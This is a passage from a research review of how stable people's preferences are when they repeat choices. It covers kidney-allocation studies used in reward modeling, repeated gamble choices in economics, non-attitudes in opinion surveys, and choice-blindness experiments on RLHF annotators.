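The 86 percent response stability is not directly comparable with the 68 percent self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, because response stability is how often a participant makes their more common choice, while self-agreement is how often two choices match. If a participant chooses A on 16 of 20 showings, response stability is 80 percent. The choices on two randomly picked showings match if both showings are among the 16 or both are among the other 4, which happens with probability (16 × 15 + 4 × 3) / (20 × 19), or 66 percent. This is slightly below the 68 percent that the formula gives for a choice probability of 0.8, because there are only 20 showings.

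Converting a group average also requires the standard deviation, because self-agreement depends on the square of each person's stability:

average self-agreement ≈ 1 − 2 × mean + 2 × (mean² + standard deviation²)

On the evenly divided pair, the mean was 0.864 and the standard deviation was 0.144, so the formula gives 80.6 percent. Adjusting for 20 showings, as in the example, lowers this to about 80 percent. With 52 participants, the margin of error is roughly 5 percentage points either way.

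Two different people would disagree on the same pair about 50 percent of the time (1 − 0.529² − 0.471²), while one person reverses their own choice 20 percent of the time. Under the variance equation, the remaining 30 points, about three fifths of the disagreement, come from differences between people that lasted through the two weeks. The other pairs that divided participants give similar results.

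| Study | Split between patients | Response stability | Self-agreement | Between-annotator agreement | Share of disagreement from lasting differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 53 / 47 | 86.4% | 80% | 50% | about 60% |
| Second | 63 / 37 | 85.8% | 79% | 53% | about 55% |
| Second | 72 / 28 | 87.9% | 82% | 60% | about 55% |
| First | 59 / 41 | 89.7% | 85% | 52% | about 70% |

Most participants had a clear preference even when the group as a whole was evenly split. At least for kidney choices, this supports Liu and colleagues' assumption that a careful annotator will usually repeat an answer on pairs that divide the group. In the text labels that Abercrombie and colleagues repeated, by contrast, annotators' own inconsistency made up about three quarters of the disagreement. Many of those items may have been ambiguous, whereas the facts in the kidney profiles were clear and participants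 could weigh them differently according to their values.

### Lapses, skimming and close calls

In the second study, participants departed from their usual answer on 0.4 to 1.0 percent of showings of the uncontroversial pairs. If every departure were a lapse, meaning a random answer, the lapse rate would be twice that, or about 1 to 2 percent, because half of random answers match the usual one by chance. Lapses at that rate could explain at most about 2 of the 20 percentage points of flips on the evenly divided pair.

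Wrong clicks were rare too. After each choice in the second study, a window showed which patient would get the kidney and let participants go back. Participants went back in under 2 percent of trials for every repeated pair, including the controversial ones. Anyone who confirmed without reading would have missed a mistake, but choices on uncontroversial pairs were stable, which suggests that few mistakes got through.

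Neither check rules out skimming. In one uncontroversial pair, every difference between the patients favoured the same patient, so a participant could choose that patient after reading only one line on which they differed. On the evenly divided pair, someone who read only the top line would choose B when it showed years of life gained and A when it showed dependents. Because the order of the lines changed between showings, that person would flip often without ever lapsing on an uncontroversial pair.

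Skimming is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because it should make unusual answers faster, and they were slower. On all three controversial pairs in the second study, participants took a median of 8 seconds when they went against their usual choice and 6 seconds when they repeated it. The comparison pools everyone's answers, however, so the difference could partly reflect slower participants being less consistent.

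A slower answer fits better with a close call. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. They then used the weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. On the controversial pairs, participants were more stable when the two scores were further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54). This supports near-indifference as a cause of flips, although the test is partly circular. The model's data included the repeated pairs, so if a participant kept switching between two patients, the model would estimate closer scores for them.

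### A larger study with more features

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided that problem by estimating the weights from the pairs that were not repeated. They recruited 1,410 people through the survey company Qualtrics and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Each patient now had eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. In the easiest pairs, one patient was better on seven features and the other on one, while in the hardest each was better on four.

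Participants departed from their usual answer on 6 to 20 percent of showings, depending on the pair. Without standard deviations, these rates give only a range for self-agreement, about 87 to 93 percent on the most stable pair and about 62 to 78 percent on the least stable. The lower range includes the 68 percent from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

If every departure on the most stable pair were a lapse, participants in this study would have answered at random about 12 percent of the time, compared with at most 2 percent in the smaller study. Some of these departures were probably sincere, since in one of the easiest pairs the patient who was worse on seven features would gain 15 years of life and the other only 10. But the participants may also have been less careful than those in the earlier study, who all had an approval rate of at least 98 percent for their previous work on Prolific.

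People were less stable on pairs that the model estimated to be difficult for them, when their choices seemed to depend on many features, and when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that instability is not just random noise, because it is related to how people deliberate. The link with difficulty is good evidence that lapses aren't the only cause, but it doesn't rule out random variation. People who chose with fixed probabilities would also reverse their choices most often on difficult pairs, where they are nearly indifferent.

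The first two links may be partly a product of the method. Someone who answers carelessly will have small estimated weights for every feature, so all pairs will look difficult for that person. Boerstler and colleagues rescaled each person's weights to the same size, which removes this effect, but Keswani and colleagues don't mention doing so. Random answers also tend to spread the estimated importance across many features, even if the participant cares about only two. Inconsistency could therefore make a person's reasoning look complex, rather than result from complex reasoning.

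### Response stability and model stability

Besides using repeated pairs to see whether a person's answers changed, Keswani and colleagues tested whether the rule behind the answers changed. They fitted a separate model to each participant's 60 choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and corrected for chance agreement, much as Cohen's kappa does. This measure, which they call model stability, is high when a participant's choices in two sessions imply similar priorities.

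Low model stability is weak evidence that priorities changed, because 60 choices are too few to estimate a person's rule precisely. When Boerstler and colleagues generated choices from a fixed rule and fitted a model to each session, the models agreed with each other on only 88.6 percent of pairs. Models fitted to real participants' sessions in the second study agreed on 79.6 percent. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that participants changed how they decided. But a person with unchanging priorities who often wavers on close pairs would also produce noisier data than a perfectly applied rule, and so less similar models.

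They were also surprised that models of different people agreed almost as often, on 73.4 percent of pairs. That comparison understates how much people differ, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so had less estimation error. The repeated pairs are better evidence that lasting differences between people are large, because they need no fitted model.

A decline over time is harder to attribute to random variation. Keswani and colleagues found that model stability fell slightly as the interval between two sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Fading memory of earlier answers is unlikely to explain this, since most pairs in each session were new. The decline therefore suggests that preferences changed slightly within two weeks. But participants who left longer gaps may have been less careful, which would produce a similar correlation.

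Response stability and model stability were closely correlated (0.65). Keswani and colleagues split participants into four groups at the median of each measure and looked at how the groups developed.

| Group | People | How their choices developed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Stable answers, unstable model | 49 | same, but started with more features |
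| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable answers, unstable model | 153 | kept using many features, but their relative importance shifted |

The third group fits near-indifference best, because its members' answers varied while their estimated priorities stayed much the same. The large fourth group is harder to interpret. Keswani and colleagues report that the importance of features shifted strongly across sessions in this group, but their measure adds up the squared changes between sessions, so it can never fall. Estimation error alone would make it rise, and it would rise fastest for people with the noisiest answers. This group also answered faster than the third, which could mean they deliberated less.

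AI models predicted the fourth group's choices less accurately than the first group's. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for neural networks trained on each participant's own choices, and 5 points higher for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices. Much of this difference is unavoidable, because even the best possible predictor makes more errors when people are less consistent.

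The trend in errors is better evidence about whether people changed. For the fourth group, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. For a network trained on the first session, the researchers' regression implies that errors rose by roughly 4 points over the four later sessions. Random variation would raise the error rate from the start but wouldn't make it grow, so these people's priorities may have drifted a little.

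Keswani and colleagues offer only tentative explanations. The first two groups may have relied on fewer features because they were tired, or because they had worked out what mattered to them. The other two may not have formed settled preferences yet, or may have weighed each case afresh because a life was at stake. An AI system should arguably follow a considered change of mind and ignore one caused by fatigue, but the choices look the same in both cases. The researchers call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices alone and recommend also collecting people's reasons.

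Keswani and colleagues asked participants who completed all five sessions how much each feature had mattered to them. These reports differed most from the estimated weights among people with stable answers, who named more features than their choices seemed to depend on.

### General statements about AI behaviour

People's general views about how AI should behave appear to change much less, even over a far longer period. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited participants from the PRISM dataset back after about 22 months, and 530 took part. The researchers showed them their own description, from the first study, of how an AI model should behave, and 488 (92 percent) agreed that it still represented their preferences, even though daily AI use among them had risen from 5 to 32 percent.

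Participants had their old answer in front of them, so the 92 percent is not a rate of self-agreement. Agreeing takes less effort than writing a new description, and people may be reluctant to disown something they wrote. They can also easily endorse a broad request, such as one for honest and unbiased answers, even if they would now put something else first.

When the researchers asked participants to edit the description to match their current preferences, 248 (47 percent) changed it. At least 206 of them had just agreed that the old version still represented their views. Some edits only corrected spelling or wording, while others relaxed or replaced a rule. A better test would ask people to write a new description before seeing the old one.

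Studies in which people answer general questions again find less stability. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), 80 people repeated a questionnaire about their decision-making style after at least a month, and the correlations between old and new scores on its four-item scales ranged from 0.56 to 0.73. For the evenly divided kidney pair, self-agreement of 80 percent and between-annotator agreement of 50 percent imply a similar correlation of about 0.6 between two showings.

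In *How Stable Are Moral Judgments* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people twice, six to eight days apart, whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66. Participants changed 49 percent of their ratings at least slightly, but only 14 percent of ratings changed enough to alter the judgment itself. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), Rehren compared dilemmas like these with items from two general questionnaires about morality and found similar stability for both. The changes were also hard to explain as people changing their minds for a reason.

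General statements can still be more stable than individual choices because they usually leave difficult trade-offs unresolved. For years, someone may want an assistant to be both accurate and brief without deciding how much detail to give up for brevity. When they compare two responses that differ on that point, they have to decide, and they may decide differently each time even though their general view has not changed.

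*PRISM-X* shows such inconsistency in judgments of language models. Participants talked to four models at once, then ranked the conversations and rated them on a scale from 0 to 100. The highest-rated model was also the top-ranked one in only 68.8 percent of trials, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The average correlation between the two orderings was 0.57, which implies that up to 21.5 percent of pairs of models were in opposite order. Some of these reversals may come from imprecise use of the scale, and two question formats are not a true repeat. But participants made both judgments about the same conversations in the same assessment, so their preferences had very little time to change.

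## Repeated choices in economics and opinion surveys

Economists have asked people to repeat choices between gambles since the 1950s, and political scientists have asked the same voters the same questions more than once for almost as long. Both groups found that people often reverse their answers, and they have argued since about whether a reversal is a mistake, a sign of indifference, a change of mind or evidence that the person never had an opinion.

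### How often people reverse a choice between gambles

Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, asked about 350 business students to choose one gamble from each of 12 pairs. One pair offered $5 for certain or a gamble with a 20 percent chance of nothing, a 60 percent chance of $5 and a 20 percent chance of $10. Students could not say they were indifferent. One pair appeared twice, and 31.6 percent of 348 students reversed their choice on it. Camerer found this "distressingly close" to the 50 percent that coin tosses would produce, though he cites a similar rate, 26.5 percent, from an experiment by Starmer and Sugden.

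Students who played one of their chosen gambles for cash reversed as often as those who received a flat $2. Reversals were more common when more pairs came between the original and the repeat. When the repeat came immediately after the original, 4 of 30 students reversed (13.3 percent), and when at most three pairs came between, 24.1 percent of 112 did. Those figures imply a rate of about 35 percent for the remaining students, who saw at least four other pairs in between. Camerer suggests that poor memory contributes to reversals. If so, the 35 percent rate is the best guide to how often people reverse when they can't repeat a remembered answer.

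Students disagreed with each other on roughly 40 percent of these choices, judging from the share who took the safer gamble in each pair. Under the variance equation, inconsistency in each student's own choices would account for about three quarters of that disagreement, a similar share to that in the repeated text labels that Abercrombie and colleagues studied.

Camerer also let 80 students change their minds after they had drawn the pair they would play for money, and only two did. People who can see their earlier choice and just have to confirm it will therefore look far more consistent than people who choose again from scratch.

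Later experiments repeated many more pairs. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked 100 questions on two occasions and used the answers to compare theories of choice under risk. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, showed 37 pairs four times each to 103 students in Zurich. All but three students were inconsistent at least once, but in 81 percent of cases a student gave the same answer all four times. In the remaining cases, half of the possible pairings of answers disagree if the four answers split three to one, and two thirds disagree if they split evenly. The overall flip rate was therefore 9 to 13 percent. It was lower than Camerer's partly because many of the pairs had a clearly better option.

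### Four explanations and the flips they predict

Suppose that someone chooses between gambles x and y, and that u(x) and u(y) measure how much they value each. One explanation is that their preference is fixed but their judgment is noisy, so they choose x whenever

u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0

where ε is a random error that differs from one showing to the next. With one common choice of distribution for ε, this is the Bradley-Terry model, in which most flips occur on close pairs.

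A simpler theory assumes that people choose the option they like less with the same probability e on every question. The flip rate is then 2e(1 − e) on every pair, including those with an obvious answer.

A third possibility is that the preference itself varies. A person may be more cautious on some occasions than others, with a different utility function each time. Then

P(x) = share of occasions on which u(x) > u(y)

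and the flip rate depends on how evenly those occasions divide, even if the person has a strong preference on each of them. Someone like this never chooses a gamble that pays less whatever happens, because every utility function that values money ranks it lower.

Finally, people may mix their answers on purpose. They do so if they value a coin toss between the two gambles more than either gamble:

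V(½x + ½y) > V(x) and V(½x + ½y) > V(y)

Suppose someone can't decide how cautious to be, and judges each option by the lower of two valuations. One valuation puts gamble x at $6 and gamble y at $4, and the other does the reverse. Each gamble alone is then worth $4 to this person, but a coin toss between them is worth nearly $5 under both valuations. If the same question is repeated, the person can get something like a coin toss by choosing x sometimes and y at other times.

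| Explanation | Flips when one option is plainly better | Flips on difficult pairs | Flips on an immediate repeat that people know about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference with noise | rare | up to 50% | only if the noise differs each time |
| Constant chance of a slip | 2e(1 − e) | 2e(1 − e) | 2e(1 − e) |
| Varying preference | none if one option pays more in every case | up to 50% | none if the mood lasts |
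| Deliberate mixing | none | can exceed 50% if people alternate | yes |

*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2017) tested these predictions on 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles. The students chose between gambles that paid tokens worth 5 cents each. Ten pairs of gambles appeared three times each, with other questions in between and no warning of the repeats. In three pairs, one gamble paid at least as much as the other whatever happened. In three easy pairs, one gamble looked clearly better, and in four hard pairs neither did.

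Between 39 and 51 percent of students gave inconsistent answers on each hard pair, compared with no more than 6 percent on the six obvious pairs. An inconsistent set of three answers contains two mismatches out of three possible pairings, so the average of 46 percent on the hard pairs corresponds to a flip rate of about 31 percent. If students slipped at a constant rate, that rate would have to be about 19 percent to produce this, and 46 percent of students would be inconsistent on the obvious pairs too. Slips can therefore explain very little of the inconsistency in this experiment.

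The size of the gap in money doesn't explain the pattern by itself. Nobody was inconsistent when choosing between 98 and 103 tokens for certain, a difference of 5. In one hard pair the average payments differed by 5.5 tokens, yet 45 percent of students were inconsistent. One gamble in that pair paid either 10 or 90 tokens and the other paid between 32 and 56, so students had to weigh a higher average against a higher risk. A theory with fixed preferences and noise can explain this if the noise is greater for complicated comparisons, or if the students' dislike of risk happened to make the two gambles nearly equal in value. If preferences vary, no extra assumption is necessary, because students would prefer 103 certain tokens to 98 however they felt about risk at the time.

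### Repeats that people know about

In a later part of the same experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva showed students seven of the pairs three times in a row, after telling them about the repetition. Even so, 71 percent of students chose differently at least once. On the hard pairs, an average of 41 percent were inconsistent, which gives a flip rate of about 27 percent, nearly as high as when the repeats were far apart and unannounced.

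Forgetting or a change of mood can't easily explain these flips, because only seconds passed between the choices. The students don't seem to have reconsidered, either. They took a median of 7 seconds over a hard pair the first time and 2 seconds over each repeat, about as long as they needed to move the mouse and click. In an open-ended questionnaire, 79 percent of the inconsistent students said they had varied their answers deliberately. Many wanted to spread their risks or try both options. Another 12 percent said they had changed their minds, one student reported being indifferent, and nobody reported a mistake.

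Agranov and Ortoleva paid for only one randomly selected round, so a student who varied their answers got a random draw between the two gambles, not a share of each. Varying answers would have spread the risk if every choice had paid out, and some students may not have understood the difference. However, when 26 students at the California Institute of Technology answered one hard question three times for stakes ten times as high, half of them still varied their answers. So did 34 percent of 47 students who chose between payments now and in two weeks, and 42 percent of 57 who chose how to divide money between themselves and two others.

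Agranov and Ortoleva sometimes offered students a coin toss to choose between the two gambles for a fee of one token, and 29 percent of students paid for it at least once. A person with a single settled utility function for risk would never do this, since the coin toss can't be worth more to them than the better gamble.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people sometimes like to randomise when an experiment draws attention to the possibility. They doubt that this explains ordinary reversals, which happen when people don't know that a question will return. People could also flip between consecutive showings unintentionally if the brain estimates values with fresh noise each time. Announcing the repeats may also suggest that the experimenters want some variety. Camerer didn't announce the repeats in his experiment, and the flip rate on immediate repeats was 13 percent, about half the rate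 in Los Angeles. But that figure comes from 30 students, who faced different gambles.

Agranov and Ortoleva report a strong correlation between varying an answer when a question is repeated in a row and varying it when the repeats are far apart. Much of this correlation arises because students tended to do both on hard pairs and neither on easy ones. The link is weaker among hard pairs only, where students who varied their answers in a row had about a 54 percent chance of varying them on the distant repeats, compared with 40 percent for those who did not.

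The Zurich experiment provides a more direct test. After showing students each pair of gambles, x and y, four times, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues let them choose one of five urns. Each urn held four balls, and each ball stood for x or y. An urn with three balls for x and one for y gives x a 75 percent chance, the same proportion as choosing x on three of the four showings. If students reversed their choices to achieve a favourite mixture, their urns would match their earlier choices. The researchers statistically rejected this match.

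In another experiment, 56 of 221 people (25 percent) took a coin toss that cost money at least once, close to the rate in Los Angeles. But they took only 4.5 percent of the costly tosses available. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, also designed an experiment to separate the reasons for choosing mixtures, and concludes that unstable choice explains most cases and a true taste for mixing only a small proportion. Deliberate mixing is therefore a good explanation for many flips when repeats are announced, but probably a minor one when people have no reason to expect the question again.

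### Closeness and response times

The same two groups disagree about whether people flip because the options are close in value. Agranov and Ortoleva found that differences in expected utility predicted little once they controlled for whether a pair was hard. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that the hard pairs were also the close ones, so controlling for difficulty had already removed most of the effect of closeness. The average payments of the two options differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by at least 15 in the easy pairs.

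The Zurich experiment added 30 pairs, most with gaps between these extremes. Like Keswani and colleagues, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues measured closeness using pairs that they did not repeat. They used 20 such pairs to estimate each student's attitude to risk. Students were less consistent when the estimated values were closer, but the hard-or-easy label accounted for this effect when the analysis included only the seven pairs from Los Angeles.

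People closer to indifference were also more likely to choose a mixture when the experimenters offered one. In a second experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues halved all the prizes in some pairs, which brings the two values closer together. People left more decisions to a coin toss as a result. Closeness could therefore cause both reversed choices and deliberate mixing, and make one look like the cause of the other.

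People who reverse a choice need not be exactly indifferent between the options. Someone who is indifferent between a gamble and $10 should prefer $12 to the gamble. Agranov and Ortoleva's *Ranges of Randomization* had people compare one fixed option with a series of alternatives of different value, and let them mix the two each time. Most chose a mixture in the majority of questions, over ranges of value that the paper calls very large. In 1959, Davidson and Marschak considered treating every reversal as indifference, but warned that this would probably make indifference "all-pervasive".

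Response times offer another way to measure closeness, because people usually take longer over options that they value almost equally. The drift diffusion model, which psychologists developed to explain the speed and accuracy of simple decisions, describes how this might happen. A person accumulates evidence X from moment to moment:

X(t) = X(t − 1) + α(u(x) − u(y)) + ε(t)

They choose x when X reaches an upper threshold and y when it reaches a lower one. If the values are far apart, X moves steadily towards the correct threshold, so the choice is quick and reliable. If they are close, the noise ε(t) makes X wander, so the choice is slow and more likely to differ next time.

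At the first of the distant showings in the Los Angeles experiment, students took a median of 10 seconds over hard pairs and 4 seconds over easy ones, as the model predicts. In 2021, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer used this pattern to infer preferences from noisy choices and their response times. Response times help because choice frequencies alone can mislead. Someone who picks x slowly on 60 percent of showings and y quickly on the other 40 percent may favour x only slightly when they choose x but favour y strongly when they choose y.

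Response times also include reading and clicking, and people speed up as they become familiar with a task. In the Los Angeles experiment, the median time for hard pairs fell from 10 to 6 seconds over three widely spaced showings, although the values of the gambles had not changed. A quick answer can therefore reflect a clear preference, a familiar question or little effort.

### Voters without opinions

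Survey researchers found the same problem when they interviewed voters more than once. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared what Americans said about controversial policies in interviews two years apart. Only about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, according to the account in Caracas Chronicles' *Philip Converse* (2007), compared with the 10 in 20 that coin tosses would have produced.

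Converse did not believe that so many people had changed their minds. The overall split of opinion had hardly moved, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel changes in the other almost exactly. Answers four years apart were also about as closely related as answers two years apart. If changes of mind had accumulated, agreement over four years would have fallen to about 55 percent.

He proposed that the population consisted of two groups. Some people had a real opinion and never changed their answer, while the rest had only non-attitudes and answered as if by tossing a coin. If s is the share with real opinions, then

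self-agreement = s + (1 − s)/2

At 65 percent self-agreement, the stable share of the public, s, is 30 percent, and the other 70 percent answer at random. Agreement stays the same however long the interval, because the stable group never changes its answers and the others pick a new random answer each time.

Achen disputed this conclusion in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He argued that survey questions and their answer categories are vague, so a person with a stable opinion may still give different answers. For instance, someone who supports public housing in cities but not in suburbs could truthfully answer a general question about it either way. He estimated that this vagueness accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency in the main earlier study.

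In a simple version of his argument, everyone has a firm opinion, but the question leads them to give the opposite answer with probability e. Self-agreement is then 1 − 2e(1 − e), which equals 65 percent when e is about 23 percent. This figure does not change with the interval either. The answers from which Converse concluded that 70 percent of voters had no opinion are therefore also consistent with every voter having one.

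There is some independent evidence that the question itself affects how consistently people answer. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from surveys that had interviewed people three times. Reliability varied with features of the question, and questions with more answer options tended to be more reliable. This is hard to explain if instability comes only from the respondents. But it doesn't prove that people have firm opinions, because a better question might also help an undecided person give the same answer twice.

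### Answers that people construct

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered an explanation between these two, which Freeder and Turney summarise as people holding conflicting considerations about a policy and answering from a sample of them. Suppose someone has seven reasons to support a policy and three to oppose it, and answers according to the majority of the three that come to mind. They will support the policy 82 percent of the time and change their answer on 30 percent of repeats. The survey could not recover a single answer because they don't have one, even though they know about the policy and understand the question.

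Like Smith and Stephenson, Zaller and Feldman (1992) warn that two interviews aren't enough to separate real change from random fluctuation, and a record of flips alone can't confirm their theory. Zaller later wrote that the core of his model was still sound, but that he had paid too little attention to opinions that political leaders can't easily shape and that people may struggle to express in a survey. He said the model had left out, among others, people who judge policies by what they do for their own group.

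The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. The best-known evidence comes from gambles. Many people choose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet set a higher selling price for the second. They focus on the chance of winning when choosing and on the size of the prize when setting a price.

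People who construct a preference when asked don't necessarily reverse it later. If the question, options and setting stay the same, they may construct the same answer each time and change it only when the format changes. High self-agreement can therefore occur even when people had no preference before the question. Hoeffler and Ariely argued in 1999 that constructed preferences can also become more stable as people gain experience.

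In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) asked 308 people in Britain and Germany to choose from 15 sets of gambles, five times each. Participants could avoid a choice at a small expected cost and received no feedback. By the last round, 57.5 percent made choices that fitted a single ranking of the gambles, nearly twice as many as in the first round. They also decided faster.

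This is evidence that choices within a round became more coherent, which is not quite the same as a lower flip rate between rounds. Participants could have become quicker and more coherent by learning what they wanted or by simply adopting a rule, such as avoiding the gamble with the worst possible outcome. About a quarter of participants made all 75 decisions in line with a single ranking, if ties were allowed, and around half of these were indifferent between at least two gambles. Their indifference is enough to explain some of their reversals, because a person who likes two gambles equally can choose either without contradiction.

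### Where the explanations predict the same answers

Researchers need at least four answers per person to distinguish Converse's explanation, in which some people hold stable opinions and the rest answer at random, from one in which everyone holds firm opinions but the questions are vague. Three answers to a two-option question contain either three matching pairs or only one. If any two answers match 65 percent of the time, 47.5 percent of people must therefore give the same answer all three times under either explanation.

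| Pattern of four answers | 30% with fixed answers, 70% at random | Everyone has a firm opinion, 23% error |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 39% | 36% |
| Three to one | 35% | 46% |
| Two of each | 26% | 18% |

In principle, a few hundred respondents would be enough to detect this difference if everyone had the same error rate. But if error rates can differ, 30 percent of people may have a rate of zero and the rest a rate of one half. The two theories then predict identical answers, because a person whose error rate is one half answers exactly like a person with no opinion.

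Economists also have difficulty distinguishing a fixed preference with noise from a varying preference, because on a single pair of gambles both can produce any flip rate up to 50 percent. The difference is clearer across several pairs. Someone in an unusually cautious mood should choose the safer gamble in many pairs at once, whereas separate errors should affect each pair independently. Birnbaum's participants who reversed all 20 choices fit the pattern expected from a varying preference.

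For opinion surveys, the most useful test is to change what people are thinking about. If Zaller and Feldman are right, reminding people of a policy's cost should move those with mixed considerations towards opposing it. It should have little effect on people who have a firm opinion and are confused only by the wording.

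## Experiments that swap choices or corrupt labels

In one kind of experiment, researchers take a response that an annotator rejected, present it as the one the annotator chose, and record whether the annotator objects. In another, they reverse some of the labels in a dataset and measure how much this harms a model trained on it. Wu (2026) did both in *Aligning to Illusions* and argues that annotators' preferences are less stable than is assumed in RLHF. Annotators don't judge the same pair twice in either kind of experiment, so neither measures how often they reverse their own labels.

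### Swapped responses

Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and gave each 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's preference dataset. Participants saw the two responses side by side and picked the better one. On half the trials, they then had to explain their choice in writing on a page that showed only one response, labeled as the one they had selected. On four trials per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

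Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91 percent (95 percent interval 86 to 94), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. An objection had to be explicit, such as "This is not the answer I selected". Criticism of the displayed response did not count.

In one swap, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant had chosen a response about the devil's association with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate, and repeated its claim about Lucifer's brightness.

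Language models sorted all 200 explanations by the response they described, with some manual checks.

| What the explanation described | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| The response the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The rejected response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

In only 42 cases, participants clearly defended a response they had rejected. In 69 others, they described their real choice although they were shown a different text. They may have written from memory without reading the page, or noticed the mismatch and ignored it, but nothing they wrote suggests that their preference had changed. The 71 vague explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", would fit any choice.

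Another nine participants never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. Counting the 11 who had objected, 20 of the 50 participants noticed the swaps.

Participants' own choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time. With about 1,000 choices, the margin of error is roughly 3 points, so the match is better than guessing but below the 63 percent that Bai and colleagues reported between researchers and crowdworkers. Wu suggests that a substantial share of labels may be unstable. But the participants and the original annotators were different people, who may have firm and opposing tastes. The two groups also answered different questions, since the dataset combines labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, while Wu asked which response was better.

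If everyone in both groups picked the same response in each pair 67 percent of the time, their labels would match on about 56 percent of pairs. So the 56.1 percent figure also doesn't mean that 44 percent of the labels are wrong.

### Swapped faces

Wu adapted a method that Johansson, Hall and colleagues used in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. The researchers called the failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

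Participants objected at once to 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent). Counting what they said in a later interview raises this to at most 26 percent. They missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as swaps between similar ones, and they explained the swapped choices in as much detail and with as much confidence as their real ones. As in Wu's experiment, some people praised a feature that only the rejected face had, while others described the face they had chosen. One participant mentioned a smile, although the woman in the photograph on the table looked solemn.

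People who notice a swap may still say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a computer. Participants objected to 56 percent of the swaps. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet of all the pairs. Participants identified 83 percent of the swaps they had not objected to, and wrongly picked 3 percent of the other pairs. Ten people had never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of the others who explained their silence said they had thought they pressed the wrong key.

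Participants' pupils also widened more after swaps than after normal trials, even when they did not mention the swap, which suggests surprise. In a second experiment, 23 people saw black-and-white photographs of faces and later identified only 29 percent of the swaps they had not mentioned. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so real failures to notice were probably more common in that experiment. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up as the explanation.

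The rules for counting an objection also make Wu's result look more extreme. Grassi and colleagues counted a swap as reported if the explanation clearly referred to the original picture. Under that rule, up to 87 of Wu's 200 swaps (44 percent) would count as noticed, instead of 9 percent.

Wu argues that silent detection makes no difference in practice, because annotation platforms record only the label. This is a fair point about software errors, since few annotators would notice if a program stored the wrong response. In ordinary annotation, however, nobody swaps the label after the annotator clicks, so the 91 percent is not a rate of wrong labels.

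Choice blindness weakens one argument from the kidney studies, that wrong clicks must have been rare because hardly anyone went back to correct a choice. Some people might accept their own wrong click just as they accept a swapped response.

### Would someone who misses a swap also flip?

A person can have a firm preference and still miss a swap. Suppose an annotator always prefers response A to response B when both are on the screen, but finds B acceptable too. If they are later shown only B and told they chose it, they would have to remember A and trust their memory over the website to notice the swap. On a re-test, they would see both responses again and choose A.

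Weak preferences probably also help swaps go unnoticed. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, participants objected more often when they had been confident in their choice, and one who hadn't objected to a swap called the choice a "50:50 decision". Unnoticed swaps may therefore be more likely than noticed ones to involve near-ties, but the experiments can't show how many do.

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) comes closest to a re-test. In Singapore, 32 people each chose between 20 pairs of faces. The experimenters swapped five of each person's choices, and participants objected to 17 percent of the swaps. About six minutes later they rated every face separately, and 25 of them did so again online after about two weeks. The table shows how much higher they rated the face they had originally chosen,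 in standard deviations of their own ratings.

| What happened after the choice | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the rejected face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Swaps weakened people's preference for their original choice on the same day but didn't reverse it on average, and the effect had disappeared two weeks later. Participants rated the face they had rejected higher 23.8 percent of the time after a swap and 14.6 percent of the time without one, a difference that could be due to chance. If most missed swaps had come from people who had no preference and then argued for the rejected face, those people should have rated it higher at least half the time.

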